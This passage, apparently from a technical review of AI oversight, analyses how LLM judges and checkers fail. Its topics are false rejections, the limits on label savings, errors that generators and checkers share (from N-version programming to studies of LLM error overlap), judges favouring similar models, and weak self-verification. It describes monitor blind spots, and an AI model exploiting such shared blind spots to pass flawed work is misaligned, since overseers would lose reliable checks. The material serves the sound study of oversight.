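Stroebl and colleagues treat false rejections as the lesser problem, because the generator can try again. The precision formula mostly supports this view. Precision depends on t and f only through their ratio, so raising f from 10% to 20% lowers it exactly as much as cutting t from 90% to 45%. When the generator is right half the time, either change lowers precision from 90% to 82%. If f is zero, false rejections don't affect precision at all. If a checker accepts 10% of correct answers and no wrong ones, every answer it accepts is correct, though the user needs an average of 20 answers from the same generator to get one accepted.

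This reasoning fails when the user can't try again. Iyengar studied an agent that fixed 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. Submitting only the fixes that a language-model judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. A wrong fix and no fix both score zero, so filtering a single attempt could lower the score but not raise it. The filter would compare better if a wrong fix scored lower than no fix.

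False rejections also matter more as generators improve. Suppose the generator is right 95% of the time and the checker again has t = 90% and f = 10%. In every 100 answers, the checker rejects 4.5 wrong ones and 9.5 correct ones. About two-thirds of its rejections are therefore mistakes, and people who review them may well start to ignore it. If the user can't replace rejected work, the check is worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is at least 2.1 times the value of a correct one. When the generator is right only half the time, that threshold falls to a ninth of the value of a correct answer.

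Trying again also doesn't help if the checker rejects every valid solution of a certain kind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains how this happens with tests from real software projects. Developers write these tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject a different change that solves the same problem. This doesn't seem common in SWE-bench Verified. METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

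### How many true labels a judge can save

To use the precision formula, an overseer needs to know p, t and f. Measuring them takes *true labels*, which are verdicts the overseer already knows are right, and these usually come from experts. It would be much cheaper to have a language model judge thousands of answers and use its approval rate as the generator's accuracy.

As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, raw scores of this kind are generally biased. The checker with t = 90% and f = 10% approves 14% of the answers from a generator that is right 5% of the time, and 82% from one that is right 90% of the time. An overseer who knows t and f can correct the approval rate by subtracting f and dividing by t − f. But estimating t and f again requires true labels, and less accurate checkers need more of them. According to a bound in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge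 Evaluations* (2025), a checker that is right 60% of the time needs about eleven times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time before the correction reliably reduces the bias.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many true labels a judge can save when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This case matters most to the oversight of stronger systems. The paper starts with an example of how wrong a judge's raw scores can be. Suppose a judge grades several models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and each model answers correctly every question the judge does, and some others. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model down. This happens most often to the best model, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

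The standard repair combines a few true labels with many verdicts from the judge:

1. Have the judge score a large number of answers, and take the average.
2. Get true labels for a small random sample of answers that the judge also scores.
3. On that sample, measure the average gap between the true labels and the judge's scores.
4. Add the gap to the average from step 1.

The result is right on average, but the gap is estimated from a small sample, and noise in that estimate limits how far the method can reduce the number of true labels needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can reduce that number by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), even with unlimited verdicts. They also proved that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers.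 Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of true labels needed.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge also gives 50 wrong verdicts. In about the best case, the judge flags all 50 of the model's errors along with 50 correct answers, so half of its flags are false alarms, and it saves 47% of the true labels. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 95% of the time, but it would save no labels. High agreement with experts therefore does not show that a judge is useful.

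In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the possible saving was below a factor of two in nearly every case and often well below that. The exception was when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

The theorem concerns estimates of a model's average accuracy from randomly sampled answers, so it does not limit how well a judge can filter individual answers. It also applies only where the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the model's work. According to the asymmetry argument, this condition fails for many tasks, because a judge that could not do the work may still be very good at judging it. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible in such cases, and they extended the result to cover them. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the standard repair can reduce the number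 of true labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. To need only a tenth as many true labels, an overseer would have to use a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

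## What does it mean for a checker to be independent of what it checks?

Calling a checker "independent" can mean at least four things. It may have a *different origin*, such as another developer, other training data or other weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). It may have *different information*, as when it judges an answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. It may have *different interests*, like a surveyor who works for a house's buyer rather than its seller. Or its errors may be *statistically unrelated* to the generator's, meaning it misses the generator's errors no more often than it would if those errors fell on items at random.

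An overseer ultimately wants the checker's errors to be unrelated to the errors in what it checks, because that makes it possible to predict how many mistakes will get through. The other kinds of independence are reasons to expect unrelated errors. Two developers are less likely to leave the same gap in their training data, a reviewer who hasn't read an argument can't be misled by it, and the buyer's surveyor has no motive to keep quiet about damp. But an honest surveyor who works for the buyer and has never met the builder can still miss a cracked drain because it is underground, and the builder may have missed it for the same reason.

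A checker's errors can also be unrelated to those of the system it checks when both have the same origin. If a language model writes the code for Freivalds' test, the test will catch that model's wrong matrix products as often as it catches wrong products from any other source, provided the code is correct and the random vectors stay secret.

Keeping people apart also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against using separately written versions of the flight software for its 777 airliner. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, it did so because this would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

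### Shared difficulty

Let g(x) be the chance that the generator errs on item x, and m(x) the chance that the checker would miss that error. The chance of an undetected error on x is then g(x) × m(x). Averaged over all items, undetected errors occur at the rate

E[g]E[m] + Cov(g, m).

Here E[g] is the generator's average error rate and E[m] is the checker's average miss rate. Cov(g, m) is the *covariance* of g and m, the average of g(x) × m(x) minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if the checker tends to miss more errors where the generator tends to err, and negative if it tends to miss fewer there. If the generator's errors and the checker's misses are unrelated, the covariance is zero.

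Suppose that 90% of items are easy and 10% are hard:

| Items | Share of all items | g | m | Undetected errors, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0% |
| All | 100% | 0.068 | 0.105 | 3.1% |

Multiplying the generator's average error rate by the checker's average miss rate, as if their errors were unrelated, predicts undetected errors on 0.7% of items. The true figure is 3.1%, over four times as high. The checker's average miss rate is 10.5%, but it misses 45% of this generator's errors because about three-quarters of them are on hard items, where the checker misses more.

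The only thing the generator and checker in this example need to have in common is that they do worse on the same items. If the generator instead had the same 6.8% error rate on easy and hard items, the covariance would be zero and the same checker would miss only 10.5% of the generator's errors. The covariance would also be zero if the checker were equally good on every item.

If the checker has read the generator's reasoning and finds it persuasive, m(x) itself goes up. Reliability models often leave out this kind of influence. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that most of these models suit only cases where the different versions of a system are developed in rigorous isolation.

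### Where the formula comes from

The idea comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its advocates hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. They let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the rate at which both fail, over all inputs, is

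E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Var(θ), the variance of difficulty across inputs, is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee compare varying difficulty to tossing two similar coins under changing conditions. Under some conditions each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under others 60%. If both conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

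The gap can be proportionally much larger than in the one-percentage-point case when failures are rare. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty that they assumed, achieving that rate would take 17 programs. They had no data on how much difficulty actually varies, so the numbers are only illustrative.

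Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, separated three claims that engineers had often treated as one. The first is that the teams worked independently. The second is that, on any particular input, learning whether one program fails doesn't change the probability that the other will. The third is that the same holds for an input chosen at random. Eckhardt and Lee accept the first two claims and show that the third can still be false.

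*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates this with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps and needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the second is more likely to fail as well. In the worst case, both pumps fail in the harshest 10% of conditions and work in the rest. The system then fails 10% of the time, the same as with one pump, rather than the 1% expected if the pumps failed independently.

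### Methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. This replaces the variance of difficulty with the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. So in theory, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, applied the same reasoning to a generator and a checker.

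If the checker in the table above missed 11% of errors on easy items and 6% on hard ones, its average miss rate would still be 10.5%. But because the covariance would be negative, it would miss only 7% of this generator's errors, and undetected errors would fall from 3.1% of items to 0.5%.

There is some evidence that this happens with real checks. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from an experiment on railway signalling software. In the experiment, 27 students read code and 36 ran tests to find the eight faults planted in each of two programs. In the second program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%, but the two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and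 28% of the testers missed another.

If these misses were unrelated, an average of 21.7% of the faults would get past both a reader and a tester working separately. Using the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 17.9% would. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the figures were 19.4% and 19.9%. With only eight faults per program, these results show that a negative covariance is possible, but not that reading and testing usually have one. In their 2001 review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

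Low covariance also doesn't make up for a high miss rate. In the example above, a checker whose errors are unrelated to the generator's but which misses half of all errors would leave undetected errors on 3.4% of items. That is slightly worse than the original checker, even though the original has a large positive covariance.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program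 had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so joint failures expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

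Programmers who never spoke to each other made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

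About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that one cause might be that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the ones many people make. Using programmers from two universities didn't help much, since every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise without the discipline N-version programming requires, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. By contrast, they said, UCLA's own study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults its programmers removed before acceptance.

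Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, which suggests that their development was not unusually careless. They thought their short specification left more room for diversity because it described what the program should do but not how, while UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms. They also pointed out that the UCLA study counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Programs with apparently unrelated faults can still fail on the same input. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, using methods close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

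Another criticism matters more for checking. One of the former students argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if the programs make similar errors, so failures on the same input need not all count. Comparing two programs does reveal a problem if they give different wrong answers. But when Knight and Leveson's programs voted separately on each of the 241 results, the outcome was the same. Each result is a yes or a no, so programs that get the same one wrong give the same answer, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

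The reply is convincing on most of these points. It does not show that professional programmers would share as many errors, although a program by one participant with over ten years of experience had faults that caused failures on the same inputs as faults in a program by a student with no experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the program they studied, not that extra versions are useless. Majority votes among three of their programs failed far less often on average than single programs.

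### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
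| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests, out of a million, on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number that independence predicts | about 126 | about 115 |

Using a different agent system reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. Many programs also failed on the same inputs as programs written in other languages.

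The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. In each language, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 tests. These are probably the same 419 tests, in which case one mistake accounts for nearly all of the overlap. This shows that using different developers does not guarantee unrelated errors, but it is weak evidence of how often language models share errors on other tasks.

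*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that studies of diversity in code from language models have focused on differences in syntax and meaning, which don't show whether the programs fail independently.

### Is independence just reliability under another name?

A skeptic might say that the false acceptance rate already accounts for all of this. Suppose an overseer collects a representative sample of this generator's own errors and finds that the checker misses 45% of them. The generator errs on 6.8% of items, so undetected errors occur on 45% of 6.8%, or 3.1% of items. This figure is correct, and calculating it doesn't require the covariance.

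The skeptic is right in this case that a miss rate measured on the generator's own errors already reflects the dependence between generator and checker, so a further penalty would count it twice. But the 45% describes the generator and checker together. As Popov and Strigini point out, the share of errors that a checker catches can't be defined without assuming a particular generator or population of generators. Their example is a program that computes sines and a checker that includes a test for answers above 1. That test would catch every error of a program that wrongly returns 1.3, but none of the errors of one that returns 0.5 when the answer is 0.9.

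Independence therefore matters when the overseer has measured the checker's miss rate on errors from a source other than the one being checked. Engineers often plant faults in a program and count how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini warn that a planted software fault's chance of escaping may be unrelated to a real one's. They are more comfortable with tests of how computers cope with cosmic rays, because engineers can expose a machine to stronger radiation of the same kind and produce the same mix of faults faster. Nobody has a comparable way to speed up the mistakes of programmers or language models.

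The same problem arises when the generator changes. Suppose a new version of the generator in the table makes no errors on easy items but errs on 60% of hard ones. Its overall error rate falls from 6.8% to 6.0%, but undetected errors rise from 3.1% to 3.6%, even though the checker is the same. An overseer who kept using the old miss rate of 45% would expect undetected errors to fall to 2.7%. The coding tests that Iyengar studied also missed a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

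Independence also matters when one check follows another. Suppose the overseer adds a second checker with the same miss rates as the first, and that on any given item the two miss errors independently. Each misses 45% of the generator's errors, and 27% get past both. That is more than the roughly 21% expected if their misses were independent across all errors, because the errors the first one misses are nearly all on hard items. Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating the same kind of check always does worse than independence predicts, unless every fault is equally hard for that kind of check to find. In the second railway program, two code readers would both miss 25% of the faults, while independence predicts 19%. A reader and a tester would both miss only 18%, even though testers were less accurate than readers on average.

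Lastly, the skeptic's measurement requires someone to know which of the generator's answers are wrong, and often nobody does. Knight and Leveson described a common argument for writing two versions of safety-critical software, which is that engineers could run both on huge numbers of inputs and assume the output is correct whenever they agree, instead of working out the right answers. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they might have missed errors that both versions shared.

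An overseer who doesn't have the true answers can make the same mistake with a generator and a checker. In the original example, the checker flags 3.7% of items, assuming it rejects no correct ones. Suppose the overseer knows only that the checker catches 89.5% of errors on average, and assumes that its misses are unrelated to the generator's errors. The overseer would then estimate that the generator errs on 3.7% ÷ 0.895 = 4.1% of items and that 0.4% of items contain undetected errors. The real figures are 6.8% and 3.1%, but the overseer couldn't learn this from the checker's verdicts.

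## How often do different language models make the same mistakes?

Two language models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will be right or wrong together on 82%. For two independent models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%. High agreement between two strong models is therefore weak evidence that they share mistakes.

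*Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Error consistency is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "observed" is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 10 questions, and they would be right or wrong together on about 82% of the 1,000. If they both miss 55, they are right or wrong together on 91%, and their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

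This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though comparing them would show that at least one is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead looks only at questions that both models get wrong, and counts how often the models choose the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as error consistency, but "observed" is now the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. If every question has k options, "expected" is

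a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The last term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

For example, suppose two models are both certain of the right answers on the easy half of a four-option test. On the hard half, both give 40% to the right answer and 60% to the same wrong one. They agree on all the easy questions and 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. Expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52%, so CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. If the models favored different wrong answers, CAPA would fall to 0.125, but error consistency would be 0.43 in both cases.

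### Leaderboards and résumés

Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, run by Stanford. The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates each feature's effect while holding the others fixed.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
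| Options per question | Usually 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Same, if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On Helm, two strong models from different developers tend to share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same developer. Choosing a checker from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. Models with different company labels can also make almost all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of Helm's questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two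 models.

In a third task, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how often the models make the same mistakes, because a wrong human rating shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

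### Judges that favor similar models

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each developer to judge other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions. A weaker model is right on 600, including 40 that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 160. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge marks 560 + 96 = 656 of the weaker model's answers correct. A stronger model is right on 900 questions, including 120 that the judge gets wrong. At the same 60% rate, the judge marks only 780 + 48 = 828 of its answers correct.

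A judge like this redoes the task, so it can't benefit if checking is easier than generating. Goel and colleagues ran a closer test of checking. Nine open models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, without seeing an answer key. The researchers measured the 39 models' accuracy and their similarity to each judge by having them answer the same questions as multiple choice.

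Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

Much of the 0.84 correlation comes from accuracy, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. With accuracy held fixed, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Squaring these shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain. The five judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters had correlations of 0.60 or more, while the four larger ones had 0.45 or less, so the bias may be weaker still in today's best judges.

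A model similar to the judge can get a higher score because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers or rejects fewer of its right ones. Only accepting wrong answers lets bad work through, and an average score doesn't distinguish the two. Goel and colleagues also note that they have shown a correlation rather than a cause, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without harming its abilities.

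When a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model tended to gain more if the two were less similar. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

### Do better models share more of their mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. Regressions by Kim and colleagues also suggest that similarity rises with accuracy.

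Better models might share fewer mistakes in total even if a larger fraction of their mistakes are shared. Suppose two models each err on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.5%, while their successors each err on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 3%. The number of shared mistakes falls by more than half, but their share of each model's errors rises from 25% to 60%. If one successor checks the other's work and misses the errors they share, it would catch at most 40% of the other's errors.

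Errors in the answer key could produce a trend like this by themselves. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and two models err independently. If each model is actually right half the time, only about 5% of their apparent joint errors come from the key. If each is actually right 95% of the time, both will be marked wrong for giving the true answer to about 45 of the 50 faulty questions, and both will actually be wrong on only two or three of the other 950. About 95% of their apparent joint errors then come from the key, and the models give the same answer in all of those cases.

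In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers to a set of estimation questions. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so bad references were not the main reason these models erred together. But these were small models, and bad references should be a bigger problem for strong ones.

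Some wrong options also attract nearly everyone, but Kim and colleagues used a chance baseline that treats all wrong options as equally attractive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models may also prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026) found this preference across 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, but it came mostly from one very small model.

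*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controlled for such habits by shuffling each model's own wrong answers. On graduate-level science questions that both models got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 67% of the time (31% after shuffling) and as Claude Sonnet 71% of the time (38% after shuffling). These figures come from only 15 questions for Haiku and 14 for Sonnet.

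In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match by chance. Pairs shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicts, with an average score of about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, the estimate doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

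Models can seem quite similar just because they struggle with the same questions. Suppose the two models in the CAPA example spread their errors on hard questions evenly over the three wrong options, so that they shared no preference for any wrong answer. They would still score 0.25, because both do worse on the hard half. However, Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend they observed.

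Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that difficulty played a larger role. Their statistical model gives each language model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, so it also accounts for some options being more tempting than others. On Helm, this removed most of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of language models.

But Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. When they fitted only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, and the correlation between them appeared as they added other developers' models. They conclude that they can't settle the matter with Helm. On Hugging Face's more varied set of models, they found two clusters that follow developer and model family rather than subject, so at least some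 of the overlap there reflects how people built the models.

If the generator and checker make the same mistake, it goes undetected whatever its cause, so the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A checker from a different model family may catch errors that come from one developer's training data, but it probably won't help with a question that is hard for every current model.

### Open-ended work and newer models

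Matching errors are more likely on multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers, but models also err together on tasks without fixed options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculations, correlations between models' results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

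The estimation study found average correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models on its four data sets. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than other models, though they were on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied.

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which models will make the same mistakes. They took pairs of models' answers to ordinary open-ended prompts and measured how much shorter the two texts became when a program compressed them together instead of separately. Texts that share more patterns shrink more. After they adjusted for how often each character appears, the pairs with the most shared patterns had an average overlap score of 0.167 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for the pairs with the fewest. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The method could help an overseer choose a checker without knowing the correct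 answers, but they have not tested whether checkers chosen this way catch more errors.

It is unclear whether mistakes are still growing more alike as models improve. Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy instead of reporting its effect, and the best recent evidence on code suggests that mistakes are growing less alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* compared programs by 12 models on 224 problems. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance predicts, rising to 72% on unusual inputs such as the largest ones allowed. But the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Shared failures exceeded chance by 0.8 standard deviations for the least similar pair of models, which included the strongest model in the study, and by 2.4 for some pairs of weak ones. The study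 left out the largest frontier models, and its chance baseline assumes that all tests of the same type are equally hard.

Some of the shared mistakes in code come from the task description, which can mislead programmers much as a faulty answer key misleads graders. Ron and colleagues traced some of their agents' failures to a specification that didn't say which of two mathematically equivalent ways to measure an angle the program should use. The two give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

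Counting failed tests can also hide shared mistakes. In the 12-model study, 34 partly correct programs for one problem produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, but a reading of the code showed that most of them contained the same mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's cells were arranged.

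## Do models overlook their own mistakes more than other models' mistakes?

A language model checking its own answer has the same training and the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote the answer. Even different models make many of the same mistakes, so a model should be worse at catching its own mistakes than another model's. Most studies find that it is, but their explanations differ. The question may be so hard that any checker of similar ability would miss the error. The model may make the same mistake again when it reworks the problem. It may also rate its own output above equally good output from others, which is called *self-preference*.

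### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, ranging from sudoku to graduate-level science. Each checker received a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned in writing, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. The solutions came from the checker itself, from other models in its family, and from models in other families.

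Their main measure is *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − the generator's unaided accuracy.

If a user keeps drawing solutions until the checker passes one, accuracy can't exceed the checker's precision, so verifier gain is roughly the most this procedure can add to accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested the procedure with 144 generator-checker pairs, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten draws than with three.

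A checker's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can be misleading. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. A checker that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones is right only 81% of the time, yet 98.6% of the solutions it accepts are correct (its precision), a gain of 8.6 percentage points.

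Verifier gain was lowest when models checked their own solutions, a little higher when they checked solutions from other models in their family, and highest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Models also accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own, which is consistent with the bias toward similar models that Goel and colleagues measured with CAPA.

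Part of this pattern would appear even if checkers treated every generator alike. For example, a checker might accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Its gain would be 12 points with a generator that is right 80% of the time and 27 points with one that is right 40% of the time, because the weaker generator leaves more errors to remove. Most of the other models a strong model checks are weaker than it is, so its gain would tend to be smaller on its own work. False acceptance rates don't depend on the number of errors, but a strong model's errors tend to be on hard questions, where any checker would miss more.

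Lu and colleagues also count a base model and its further-trained version as separate families, so some of their cross-family pairs share a developer and much of their training.

Training models to reason made self-checking less useful. Lu and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen models before and after this training. Problem-solving improved by an average of 8% in one generation and 35% in the other. The gain from self-checking fell in both, while the gain from checking other model families' answers rose.

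One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they write it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If these phrases reflect real checks, the model has already missed the errors left in a finished solution and will probably miss many of them again.

Checking helped more with mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on recall. Gains were also low for matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues say this is because there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product. Freivalds' test is such a shortcut, but a model has to think of using it and then do the arithmetic correctly.

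All of these models had open weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The effect of reasoning training suggests that current models might gain even less from checking their own work, but the study doesn't test this.

### Six checkers and the same wrong answers

A fairer test has every checker judge the same errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with six open models that take both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images, and then each one judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the six models without knowing which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts.

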